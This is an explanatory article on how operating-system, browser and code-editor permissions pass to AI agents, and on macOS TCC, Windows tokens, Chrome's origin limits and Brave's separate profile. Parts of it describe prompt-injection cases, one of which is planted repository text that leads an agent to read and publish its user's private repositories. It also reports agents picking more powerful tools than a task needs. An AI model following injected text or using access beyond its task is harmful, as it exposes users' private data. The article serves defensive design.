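# The mismatch between operating system permissions and the AI agents that inherit them

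## Permissions, processes and agents: the basic terms

An operating system is the software that shares a computer's processor, memory, files and devices among the programs running on it. It also handles access control, which means deciding whether a program may read a particular file, use the microphone or contact another machine. Windows, macOS and Linux base most of these decisions on which user the program runs as, and macOS also considers the application involved. Web browsers add their own rules for websites. All these rules long predate AI agents, which are language models connected to software that can carry out actions, and they have no separate category for agents. An agent normally runs inside an application that the user already trusts, such as a terminal (the window in which people type commands), and acts with that application's permissions.

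### What happens when a program opens a file

A *process* is a running program. It cannot read the disk directly, so it passes a file name to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which either opens the file or returns an error. The outcome depends on the requester's identity, the file, the requested operation, and a rule that someone stored earlier.

The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* describes how the kernel checks a process's permission to use a file. If a process asks to read a tax return three folders deep, the kernel works through the folders one at a time, and the process needs permission to search each one or the request fails. At the file itself, the kernel compares the process's user ID, a number that identifies an account, with the file owner's. Every file has nine permission bits: read, write and execute for the owner, the same three for a group of accounts, and the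 same three for everybody else. The kernel applies whichever set fits the process and ignores the rest. The administrator account, root, traditionally bypasses the whole check.

Windows stores more detailed rules in an *access control list* for each file. Each entry in the list allows or denies certain rights to a user or group. Microsoft's *Interaction between threads and securable objects* describes how the system checks access by comparing this list with an access token, a record of the user's identity and groups that is attached to the process. Rights add up, so if one entry lets a group read a file and another lets one member of the group write to it, that member can do both. According to Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works*, an entry can name a user account, a group account or a logon session, so it cannot name a task.

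A *principal* is any identity that a system recognises when it decides whether to allow an action. On a personal computer it is usually a user account. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder compared this kind of arrangement to a guard at a door who holds a list of authorised names. They used *principal* for the identity that the guard checks, and considered the principal accountable for what a process does.

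The process in the tax example supplied only a file name, which conferred no rights. The request succeeded because of who the process was running as, and it would have succeeded for any other file that user could access. Security researchers call this *ambient authority*, meaning authority a program can use just by naming a resource, because of who it runs as. A process cannot declare that it wants the tax return for one purpose and not for another, and the stored rule cannot express such a condition. Saltzer and Schroeder also described the alternative, a *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that a process must present for each object it uses.

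### Inherited identity

Processes start other processes. A terminal starts a shell, the program that interprets typed commands; the shell starts a test program; the test program may start a small database. A running program and everything it has started, directly or indirectly, form a *process tree*. Each process in the tree has its own ID number and a record of its parent, but it receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*. Only certain specially marked programs switch to another account when they start. Windows works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process that runs on a user's behalf has a copy of that user's token.

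Copying the identity made good sense while a person typed the commands, since everything in the tree was that person's doing, more or less.

A *permission unit* is whatever a system attaches a grant to. For the file checks above, the unit is the user account or group. macOS adds a layer in which the unit is the application. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, an app needs the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, the Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes, and it can access the whole disk only if the user adds it in System Settings. The subsystem responsible is Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) notes that TCC's rules are separate from the files' own attributes and apply to command tools as well as apps. A Mac program must therefore pass both the user check and the app check,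 and macOS generally applies a terminal's app permissions to the commands that start inside it. The same article recommends granting Full Disk Access as the simplest first step when folder permissions cause trouble, but warns that this can leave many apps with access to private data they do not need.

### Least privilege, in principle and in practice

The standard remedy for unneeded access is *least privilege*, the rule that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder, who gave the rule its classic statement, supported it mainly because it limits "the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also shortens investigations into the misuse of a privilege, because there are fewer programs to examine.

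Few organisations come close to granting only the permissions each task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site, that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Some unused permissions are needed for jobs that happen only once a year, but that hardly accounts for a gap of this size. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the gap to businesses settling for permissions by job role, because nobody could do the work of reissuing a person's permissions for every task. Parkinson and colleagues add that excess permissions persist because their holders never exercise most of them. For example, an accountant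 whose account can open the engineering folder will probably never look inside.

### What an agent is made of

The word "agent" has had many meanings in computing. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) proposed a short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) chooses the actions, and ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, carries them out.

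*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in the version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that runs on the user's own computer. The harness sends the model a text that combines the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists a folder's contents. The harness makes the call, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the model answers.

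The model never accesses the user's disk directly. Codex connects to the model over the network, and every effect on the user's machine comes from the harness or a process the harness has started. One of Codex's standard tools is a shell tool that only starts new processes. To the kernel, a running agent is an ordinary process tree in which every process has the user's ID.

Agents usually get further tools from *MCP servers*, programs that offer tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. These tools can be subject to different limits from the agent's own commands. Codex, for example, has a *sandbox*, a boundary the operating system enforces on what a process tree may read, write or contact. Bolin explains that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own restrictions.

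An agent may also start a *subagent* to do part of its task. Willison left the words "set by a user" out of his definition because a subagent's goal comes from another model.

### Why spare permissions matter more for agents

An agent's duties may change much faster than an accountant's, sometimes several times in an afternoon. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of access token, a credential that stands in for the user's password. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (project folder) that the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository, so a narrower token would be enough. But the user next asks it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the request after that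 may concern a different repository. Needs can also change partway through a task if it turns out to require unforeseen steps.

People want this flexibility from an agent, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that it makes least privilege both more important and harder to achieve, because developers are tempted to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Agents also sometimes use access they don't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six chose a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

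*Prompt injection* is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is possible because the agent's loop puts the user's request, the contents of files and the text of web pages into the same input to the model, with no hard boundary between what the user ordered and what the agent came across. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) says that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) considers it infeasible to make models resistant to such manipulation in the foreseeable future. It recommends treating the model as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email, with protections that hold whatever the model does. In the four open-source agents the paper examined, trusted and untrusted text shared one context, where successive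 tools left their results for the next to use.

An injected instruction can use only the permissions that the agent already has or can obtain. In one reported case, text planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. The agent's access token covered all of those repositories. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack without any improvement to the model.

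An agent can do damage without an attacker if it misreads a request or gets a folder name wrong. OpenAI warns that Codex in its full access mode, which does not confine it to the project folder, might perform "unintentional destructive actions" and lose data. Researchers who design permissions for agents tend to treat attacks and mistakes together. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 15 specify what they defend against, and most of those guard against a well-meaning agent that goes wrong because of injected text or its own errors.

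Asking the user to approve each action is the obvious safeguard, but it becomes less effective with repetition. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users could either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let everything run unchecked. Parkinson and colleagues cite another vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show whether users approved carelessly or the requests were mostly harmless. In either case, prompts that users nearly always accept are a weak substitute for restricting what the agent can do.

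### Two agents in one terminal

Suppose a Mac user gave the terminal access to the whole disk months ago to stop an error message. Today the user starts two agents in that terminal, one to fix a failing test in a code folder and the other to sort a year's tax documents into subfolders. Neither agent runs in a sandbox.

| Agent | What its task needs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Test fixer | Read and change files in the code folder; run the tests | Every file open to the user's account, including the tax documents; the network |
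| Tax sorter | Read, rename and move files in the tax folder | Every file open to the user's account, including the code; the network |

In the table, "the whole disk" excludes files that the user's account cannot access, because ordinary file permissions still apply to both agents. Some products also restrict the access shown in the last column by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the local version of Codex by default has no network access and can write only to the active workspace. The table describes agents that run without such restrictions, or whose user has switched them off.

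If a file in the code folder contains an injected instruction, the coding agent could follow it and reach the tax documents. If the tax-sorting agent mistakes one folder for another, it can rearrange the source code. The person never decided to allow either. They were thinking of two agents with separate tasks, but the machine grants permissions to the user account and terminal that both agents share.

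Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that people make fewer mistakes when a protection mechanism matches their mental picture of what they want to protect than when they have to translate that picture into very different terms. They also considered a case close to this one, in which a user responsible for valuable information sometimes wants to use the computer for unrelated work. They advised giving that user two principals, the second without access to the valuable information, to guard against accidents.

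The Mac in the example runs both jobs under one principal. The two harnesses have separate process IDs, so the system could tell them apart, but no access rule refers to those IDs. Sharing a principal also obscures who is responsible. If a tax document disappears, its permissions point to the user, who did not move it.

How can a system tell agents apart when they share a user and an application, and how can anyone fit a grant to a task whose needs may change along the way? These questions need separate answers. Giving each agent its own account would keep the test fixer out of the tax folder, but each account could still hold far more access than its job requires, and keep it long after the job is done. A grant limited to these two folders but attached to the terminal would still let each agent into the other's folder.

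## How a terminal's permissions reach the programs it starts

The test fixer and the tax sorter have identical access because the same terminal started both. On Linux and Windows, a new process gets most of its authority at launch, when the system gives it copies of what its parent holds. macOS does this too, but TCC copies nothing. Whenever a process requests protected data, TCC identifies the app responsible for that process and applies that app's settings. An agent's access on a Mac therefore depends on both what the terminal held when it started the agent and what the user has allowed the terminal to do, before or after that.

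### Linux: identity, environment and open files

To run a command, a Linux shell typically has the kernel copy the shell process, and the copy then replaces its own program with the requested one. Because the new process starts as a copy, it has whatever the shell had, including user and group IDs, environment variables and open files, unless a programmer arranged otherwise.

Environment variables are named pieces of text, such as the user's preferred language or the list of folders to search for programs. Many developers also use them to store API keys (secret strings that let a program use an online service) to keep the keys out of source code. A shell passes its exported variables to every command it starts. If the user in the example exported a cloud provider's key that morning to publish a website, both agents receive it, and by default so does every program they run.

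The cloud provider, not the local kernel, decides what such a key permits, and the provider generally can't tell which program on the laptop sent the key. An agent that could write to only one folder on the laptop could still delete a database in the cloud if it had the key and a network connection. A harness can remove these variables before it runs a command. This is worth doing, but it achieves little if the same key is also in a configuration file that the user's account can read.

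A child process can also inherit files that its parent has open. The kernel checks permissions when a process opens a file, then gives the process a number, called a file descriptor, to use for reading and writing. A child with a copy of the descriptor can use the file even if it could not have opened the file itself. Usually a child inherits only the descriptors for the terminal's input and output. Programmers can mark others to close when a new program starts, but if they forget, the child may hold a file or network connection that nobody meant it to have.

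### Windows: the access token

On Windows, a new process normally gets a copy of its parent's access token and environment variables. Unlike on Linux, where a child inherits open files by default, it receives an open file only if the parent marked the file as inheritable and started the child with inheritance turned on.

Inheriting the token matters most when the terminal has administrator rights. When an administrator signs in, Windows normally creates two tokens, one with full rights and one without most of the administrative ones, and ordinary programs run with the weaker token. If the user opens a terminal with "Run as administrator" and confirms, that terminal gets the full token, and the programs it starts get copies. Suppose a developer opens such a terminal to install a driver and an hour later starts an agent in the same window. The agent can now change system settings and other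 users' files. Windows doesn't ask for confirmation again because the agent's token already has the rights, even though the developer had only the driver in mind when confirming.

A parent can also start a child with a weaker token than its own, such as a write-restricted one, and some agent sandboxes rely on this. An ordinary shell doesn't do it by itself.

### What TCC protects on a Mac

macOS is a Unix system, so a Mac terminal passes on its user ID, environment variables and open files much as a Linux terminal does. The TCC check comes on top. Vestbø, a developer at Qt, which makes tools for building applications, traces its history in Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*. Apple added a privacy tab to the system settings in Mountain Lion (version 10.8), covering things such as contacts and location, and greatly expanded it in Mojave and Catalina (10.14 and 10.15).

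TCC now guards private data such as calendars and photos, and devices such as the camera. It also controls screen recording and keyboard monitoring. According to The Eclectic Light Company, the storage locations it protects include personal folders, removable drives, third-party cloud storage and Time Machine backups. Full Disk Access opens all these locations at once. Apple's description of the setting in macOS 13 also lists data belonging to Mail, Messages, Safari and Home, and certain administrative settings for all users of the Mac.

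macOS lets an app access individual files and folders if the user has shown either intent or consent, as the Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* calls them. A user who picks a document in a file-open dialog shows intent, and the app gets the document without further prompting. A search tool that goes through the whole Documents folder needs consent, because the user hasn't picked each file. An agent's commands nearly always need consent for the same reason.

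When an app tries to list a protected folder, a background service intercepts the request and passes it to TCC, which first checks whether the app has Full Disk Access (The Eclectic Light Company, *Privacy*, 2026). If it does, the request can go ahead. If not, and the user has never answered for that folder, macOS shows a prompt and stores the answer for that app. The company's example is Viable, which runs virtual machines. On first use, it triggered prompts for the Downloads and Desktop folders. Once the user agreed, Viable appeared in the Files & Folders settings with both folders enabled, and macOS did not ask again.

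That entry remains until the user removes it, even if they have deleted the app. It lists an app and a folder but not the job that led to the prompt.

### Finding the responsible process

A command-line tool has no window in which to explain a request, so macOS follows what The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) calls an attribution chain from the tool to an app with a graphical interface. For most tools run from Terminal, the chain ends in Terminal. macOS applies the permissions of the process at the end of the chain, called the *responsible process*, when that process or a program it started asks for protected data.

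Vestbø demonstrated the effect with a small app that tried to open the folder containing the user's calendars and printed whether it had succeeded. When he opened the app from Finder, the Mac's file manager, the permission prompt named the app, and his choice appeared in the settings under the app's name. He then reset the choice and started the same program from iTerm, a popular replacement for Apple's Terminal, and the prompt named iTerm instead. He confirmed the difference with a system command that displays the responsible process.

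Programs that share a responsible process also share the user's answers to permission prompts. Suppose the terminal in the two-agent example had no Full Disk Access, and the tax sorter triggered a prompt for the Documents folder. The user would see a request in the terminal's name and sensibly allow it. The test fixer could then read Documents too, without a prompt. A refusal would also apply to both agents.

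Quinn, an engineer in Apple's Developer Technical Support, wrote in *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* that macOS generally follows the chain from child process to parent, but that a child can break the chain and the system sometimes follows it in unexpected ways. A developer had reported that a Python helper was not getting its parent app's permissions to record the screen and monitor input. Quinn could not reproduce the fault. On macOS 15.7.1, Quinn allowed a test app to monitor input, then moved the monitoring code into a child process, where it worked without another prompt.

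In another thread, *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, a developer noticed that an app started from Terminal could use Terminal's access to Documents. Quinn declined to explain the implementation, calling it "both complex and subject to change". People who write terminals and harnesses therefore have to test which permissions their programs pass on, and test again when macOS changes.

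### The disclaim flag

Vestbø came across this because of Qt Creator, an application in which programmers write, run and debug software. In some cases, macOS requires an app to include an explanation of why it needs a permission before it can get it. Qt Creator was accumulating these explanations for contacts, calendars and photos, and Vestbø could not see why it should need any of them. Qt Creator itself had no use for contacts, but some of the programs its users were writing did. When they ran those programs from Qt Creator, TCC treated Qt Creator as responsible for them.

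Xcode, Apple's own development application, did not have the problem, and neither did the debugger LLDB. In LLDB's source code, Vestbø found a flag called *disclaim*, which a parent can set when it starts a child to make the child responsible for its own permissions. He built the flag into Qt Creator 7, which allowed Qt to remove the explanations. Some users' programs would no longer inherit certain entitlements (rights that a developer writes into an app's signature) from Qt Creator, so those users might have to declare their own. The table lists the outcomes Vestbø reported.

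| How the program started | Responsible process |
|---|---|
| From Finder | The program itself |
| From iTerm | iTerm |
| From LLDB | The program itself |
| From the editors CLion or Visual Studio Code | The editor |
| From Qt Creator, before the change | Qt Creator |
| From Qt Creator, with the disclaim flag | The program itself |

A terminal could use the same flag for agents. An agent would then need its own consent to read Documents, and the user could withdraw that consent without changing the terminal's permissions. This would be an improvement, but the flag affects only TCC, so the agent would still have the user's ID and environment variables. The flag also can't separate two agents that are the same program. If the test fixer and the tax sorter were two sessions of one product, they would again share a single entry, under the product's name instead of the terminal's.

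Requiring separate consent for each program might also be unpopular in a terminal. People run dozens of small tools there, and each one that touched a protected folder could need its own consent.

### Too much access: Full Disk Access in a terminal

Many Mac users give their terminal Full Disk Access because command tools depend on the terminal for consent, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) says he has given this access to Terminal, among other apps, because he does not want permission requests as he moves around his drives. This is a reasonable trade for someone who types the commands themselves.

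An agent started in a terminal that has access to the user's mail and message files can read them from its first command, unless something breaks the attribution chain. The user sees no prompt, and the settings list only the terminal. This conclusion rests on the general rule that programs inherit the terminal's permissions and on tests by Vestbø and Quinn, which used ordinary programs rather than agents.

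The best-known dispute over an agent and private messages on a Mac involved an app that had its own Full Disk Access permission. The journalist Jason Aten claimed that Muse, Meta's agent, had read and uploaded his messages without permission. According to Heer, Muse needed both Full Disk Access and its own Messages Connector feature to reach them. Aten said he had declined the connector and later found it switched on. Heer found the circumstances confusing, and they may remain so. But if Meta described both requirements correctly, then once Muse had Full Disk Access, the only remaining barrier was a setting inside Muse, which macOS did not control.

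Apple responded on 2 October 2026 in a statement reproduced in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026). Apple described Full Disk Access as a way to let backup apps work properly, criticised developers who use it in ways that expose everything on a user's system, and warned that the risks "will grow substantially" as agents become more capable. Gruber thinks many people misjudge the setting because of their iPhones. No iPhone permission lets another company's app read the user's iMessages, so these people click OK on a Mac and assume that Apple still protects the dangerous parts. He offers no figures, but the explanation is plausible.

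### Too little access: refusals and repeated prompts

The same permission system can also lock an agent out. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, a developer posting on Apple's forum as drewolbrich described accidentally denying Desktop access to Claude Agent, the version of Anthropic's Claude that works as an agent inside Xcode. The permission prompt surprised the developer because Xcode's existing, non-agent Claude assistant could already read Desktop files attached to a chat. The developer could not reverse the choice in the Files & Folders settings because Claude Agent was not listed there.

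TCC had stored the refusal under the agent's own program file, identified by its location on the disk. Apple's command for resetting permissions did not accept that location because it requires a bundle identifier, the standard name macOS uses to identify an app. The developer restored access by deleting the record directly from the TCC database. The agent had its own identity, separate from its host app's, but this left the user worse off because the settings provided no way to manage it.

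An identity tied to a program file also changes with updates. The example list in *macOS Privacy Permissions*, a page promoting the database viewer TCC Viewer, has separate entries for three versions of Claude recorded within one week. Of the list's 364 entries, 240 are duplicates from apps that install each update as a new program. The numbers come from promotional material and may not be typical of anyone's Mac, but they illustrate how TCC can record each release of an agent as a separate program.

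Granting access directly to a command-line program has also been unreliable. In *How to grant Full Disk Access for binary executables on Tahoe (26.1)* (2025), a user reported that command-line programs did not appear in the Full Disk Access list after being added, although apps did. Reddy, in *Emerging Issue with macOS Tahoe 26.1*, reported the same fault from customers of the security company Trellix. This fault gives users a reason to grant the access to the terminal instead. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, Apple's own stopgap for a process with no bundle identifier was also a broad grant, temporary Full Disk Access.

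After some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, connected it to Xcode through an MCP server, macOS kept asking whether to allow "cursor-vscode" to access Xcode. *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"* traces the prompts to the background process that Cursor used to start the server. That process had a generic identifier, shared with other apps built on the same framework, and lacked an entitlement for controlling other apps. Cursor's staff confirmed the missing entitlement.

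A second user found that running several agents brought up several prompts in a row. Cursor's staff said each helper process triggered its own prompt because macOS could not match the processes to one lasting identity. That explanation may be incomplete, because approvals for Safari, Calendar and Keynote survived a restart when the staff tested macOS 26.4, and the second user's Macs were centrally managed, which can affect permissions. Whatever the cause, a person facing a series of prompts in the editor's name cannot tell which agent is requesting access or why, so answering more prompts gives them no more control.

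A terminal with Full Disk Access may still be unable to read some files. In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, another user described how a developer tool's files in the Documents folder became unreadable from both Terminal and iTerm, though both had Full Disk Access. The user blamed a marker that macOS had attached to the files. This is one person's account, but it shows how hard it can be to work out what a terminal, or an agent running in it, can read.

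### What macOS 27 changed

Apple released macOS 27 (Golden Gate) on 14 September 2026, according to iClarified's *macOS 27 Golden Gate Release Notes* (2026). Several changes in this release limit what a program can do with broad permissions.

In one change, Apple moved the database that holds the user's own TCC settings to a protected location. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a developer who welcomed this because attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer alter the user's privacy settings. The change closes a serious gap, since an agent with the terminal's disk access should no longer be able to rewrite the user's other choices. It protects the database equally from both agents in the example, but doesn't change the access they already have.

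The move also causes problems for people with legitimate reasons to edit the database. In *User TCC DB inaccessible for CI setups*, a developer explained that a team had prepared virtual machines for automated testing by setting permissions in the database in advance, and that this appeared to be impossible in the macOS 27 beta. An Apple engineer replied that the location and structure of the settings were implementation details. The move would presumably also break the repair that helped the Xcode user. A commenter on Tsai's post noted that edits still worked with System Integrity Protection off, but turning it off removes a feature that guards system files even from the administrator account.

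macOS 27 also protects the data folders of certain apps that previously had no such protection. The developer whom Tsai quotes noticed that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, though it could still open the data of a password manager called MacPass. The reason turned out to be a list of selected apps built into macOS. An agent in a terminal may thus find the browser's data closed and the password manager's open, and a second agent beside it will find the same. Commenters complained that the protection also keeps people out of Firefox files that they are supposed to edit by hand. Both Tsai's post and the testing team's complaint describe the beta, so details may differ in the released version.

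The released version does change access to *containers*, the folders where macOS keeps data for individual apps or groups of apps. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that the beta and final release notes contain the same sentence about this change. Starting with macOS 15, macOS prompted the user when a program tried to read a container belonging to another developer's app. Now "such accesses are denied by default", and users can allow them only in Privacy & Security settings.

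The boundary is the Team ID, which identifies a developer's account with Apple. It separates one software company from another, but not two agents for which the same terminal is responsible. The refusal can also be hard to recognise, because it comes without a prompt and may look like a missing file. An agent might well report that the data does not exist.

*Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent* reports that, in the betas, administrators of company-managed Macs could no longer silently approve Accessibility, a permission that lets an app control the Mac. They could still approve Full Disk Access centrally, so an employee's terminal may have it without the employee having approved it.

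### Choosing folders in macOS 27.3

The promised restrictions on Full Disk Access arrived in the second beta of macOS 27.3, in November 2026. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) explains that a user adding an app to the list can now choose specific protected folders instead, and this is the default. To grant everything, the user must click through a separate warning for each type of data and enter a password. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, adds that the menu bar shows which apps have Full Disk Access. He also has some sympathy with the complaint that Apple's own Siri AI has comparable access but doesn't appear in the list.

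macOS 27.3 also narrows an app's control over other apps. In 27.2, one switch let an app send email, record the screen and operate any other app. In 27.3, an automation tool can have permission to use Mail but not Messages, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026).

Tsai found two gaps in the second beta. Apps couldn't tell macOS which folders they needed, so developers had to send users to the settings with written instructions. Users also couldn't let an app read a folder without letting it change the folder. The third beta seems to address the first gap. According to *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026), its Private Folders feature lets apps request particular sensitive folders. The prompts show how many emails or messages an app could read, according to *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps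 Access* (Levytam, 2026). That number should help people who would otherwise click OK without thinking.

These controls come fairly close to what a user would want for an agent with its own app, such as Muse, but they do much less for agents in a terminal. The published descriptions concern choices for each app. If the usual attribution chain applies, a user would have to allow the terminal to use both the code folder and the tax folder, and both agents could then use them. Separate copies of an app don't neatly solve this. Tsai had several copies of his own app on a test Mac, and the settings listed them separately but didn't show which was which. When he removed one, the others disappeared too.

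Permissions that users granted earlier also remain in effect after the update, according to Apple's announcement. The terminal in the two-agent example will therefore keep its Full Disk Access under macOS 27.3.

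## How browsers, editors and agent runtimes share their access with agents

Operating systems grant access by user account and, on a Mac, by app. Many host apps divide their access further. A browser separates websites and gives each extension its own permissions. A code editor asks whether the user trusts a publisher or a project folder, and an agent that answers chat messages may keep a separate conversation for each contact. These divisions exist only inside the app, so the operating system still treats a browser with 20 sites open as one user's process tree. Agents fit these divisions no better than they fit user accounts. An agent in a browser, for example, is not a website, and its job usually involves several.

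### Origins, cookies and sessions

The web's basic permission unit is the *origin*. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) defines it as a page's scheme (usually https), host (the site's name) and port (a number that identifies a service on that host). Under the *same-origin policy*, a script (a program in a web page) from one origin cannot read pages from another. If a user has a recipe site open in one tab and a bank in the next, the recipe site's script cannot read the bank balance. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that browsers reinforce this rule with *site isolation*, which puts different sites in separate processes.

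The policy matters because of how people stay signed in. After checking a password, the bank gives the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. The bank treats any request with a valid login cookie as coming from the customer. The cookies and other stored data that keep a user signed in make up a *session*. A session is another form of ambient authority, because whoever operates the browser gets the customer's access just by opening the bank's page.

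Browsers also attach some other permissions to sites. They ask the user before letting a site use the camera or the user's location, and they allow certain operations, such as opening a pop-up window, only after the user has clicked or typed something.

### How an agent crosses from one site to another

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes products such as Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas as conventional browsers with an added side panel for the agent. Both the user and the agent can operate the pages. As in other agents, the model receives a single running history at each step, and that history covers every site the agent visits.

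Suppose the tax sorter runs in such a browser, and the user asks it to look up a year's interest at the bank and enter the figure on an accountant's website. The agent reads the bank's page, which puts the figure into the history, and then types it into the accountant's form. The same-origin policy doesn't block this, because no script on either site has read the other site. Yet neither site could have moved the figure by itself. Instructions on the accountant's site could also influence what the agent does when it returns to the bank, where it is logged in as the customer.

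Content from different origins can also mix within a single page, because many pages contain frames that other companies fill, often with advertising. The browser keeps a frame's scripts away from the surrounding page, but the harness may turn the whole page into one text or image for the model. *What It Is, Not What It Says* argues that the model then can't reliably tell the site's content from a third party's. It quotes the browser maker Brave, which calls the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions from a page. This is a little too sweeping, because the policy still restrains ordinary scripts, though not the agent, which acts as the user.

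Permission prompts have a similar weakness, since they rely on a person to read them and click the button. *The Agent Clicks Approve* reports that injected text led browser agents to authorise access that their tasks did not require. Such an approval can outlast the task, because a connection between online services often remains until someone removes it.

### Extension permissions

An extension is a small program that adds features to a browser. Its developer lists the browser functions it needs, such as access to the history or the open tabs, and the sites it needs to read or change. Chrome warns the user about the more sensitive items at installation. The user can later limit the extension's access to particular sites, or to when they click its icon.

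A browser extension with permission for two sites can carry data between them, which an ordinary page script can't. This is safe enough for a tool with one narrow function, such as checking spelling. An agent packaged as an extension is harder to restrict, because its developer can't predict which sites users will need and has good reason to request access to all of them. The permission also applies to the extension rather than to a particular task, so a site the user allowed for Monday's task is still available on Friday.

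*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes controls in Google's business version of Chrome that let a company's administrators manage extension permissions centrally and highlight signs of risk. These controls help an employer decide which extensions to allow, but they don't limit an extension's access to what a particular task requires.

### Chrome's limits on an agent's sites

Google has published a design that comes closer to doing this for the agent built into Chrome, whose *auto browse* feature carries out multi-step tasks on websites. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) recognises that an agent must work across sites, for instance to read a list of ingredients on one and fill a shopping cart on another. But a compromised agent that can use any site effectively bypasses site isolation, and on their own computer the user will be signed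 in to many of those sites.

Chrome gives each agent session two lists of origins, which Google calls *Agent Origin Sets*. The agent may read content from origins on the read-only list, and may also click and type on those on the read-writable list. Before the agent opens a page on a new origin, a separate gating function checks whether the origin is relevant to the task. Chrome also withholds from the model any frame from an unlisted origin, such as an unrelated advertisement. Chrome allows model-written web addresses only if they are known and public, because an address can itself contain private data.

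A *User Alignment Critic*, a second model built with Gemini, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, which makes it harder for a page to manipulate. A variant of this critic checks new origins. The browser can enforce the origin lists strictly, but their contents depend on a model's judgement. If the critic wrongly classifies a site as relevant, the limit gives no protection there.

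Chrome also requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking and medical information, or signs in with a saved password. The model never receives the password directly. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for permission or let the user finish the step.

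Unlike the design, the first version tracked only the read-writable list, so it lacked the category of sites that an agent may read but not act on. In August 2026, Berschadski described the restriction to relevant origins as one of three core pillars of Chrome's agent security, but did not mention the two lists or say whether Google had added the second. The feature has gained users since the first version. It reached Android phones in the United States in August for subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026). In December, Google extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India, according to *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026).

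Even the full design would restrict access only by site. If a task requires one message from a webmail service, listing that service gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, because the session covers all of it. Berschadski writes that an employee's agent cannot access data that the employee is not authorised to access. This limit is necessary, but it still allows the agent as much access as the employee has.

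### Brave's separate profile

Brave instead creates a new profile when the user turns on AI browsing, its agentic feature. This profile and the user's regular one do not share cookies, logins or stored data. If a page manipulates the agent, the agent cannot use a bank session that the user has open in an ordinary window. Like Chrome, Brave has a second model check the agent's actions without receiving raw page content. It also bars the agent from the browser's settings pages, the extension store, unencrypted sites and sites flagged as dangerous.

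Chrome gives the agent the user's logins and tries to limit which sites it can use, while Brave allows most sites but starts the agent without those logins. Brave's approach depends less on a model's judgement, but the agent can do less. It can compare prices across shops, but it cannot fetch the bank statement in the tax example unless the user signs in to the bank inside the agent's profile. After that, any later task in that profile can presumably use the session until it expires or the user deletes it.

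Brave asks for permission only before actions that the checking model flags as risky, rather than site by site, because people learn to ignore frequent prompts. It may reconsider this after seeing how people use the feature. By May 2026 the feature was available in all of Brave's release channels, but only to users who switched on an experimental setting. Brave warns that its safeguards do not eliminate the risk of prompt injection.

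### Editor extensions

Code editor extensions can have much broader rights than browser extensions. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, runs extensions in a process called the extension host. According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, this process has the same permissions as the editor. An extension can therefore read and write files, contact other machines, start programs and change the settings of the user's workspace. A coding agent installed as an extension has these rights, as does an extension that only formats text.

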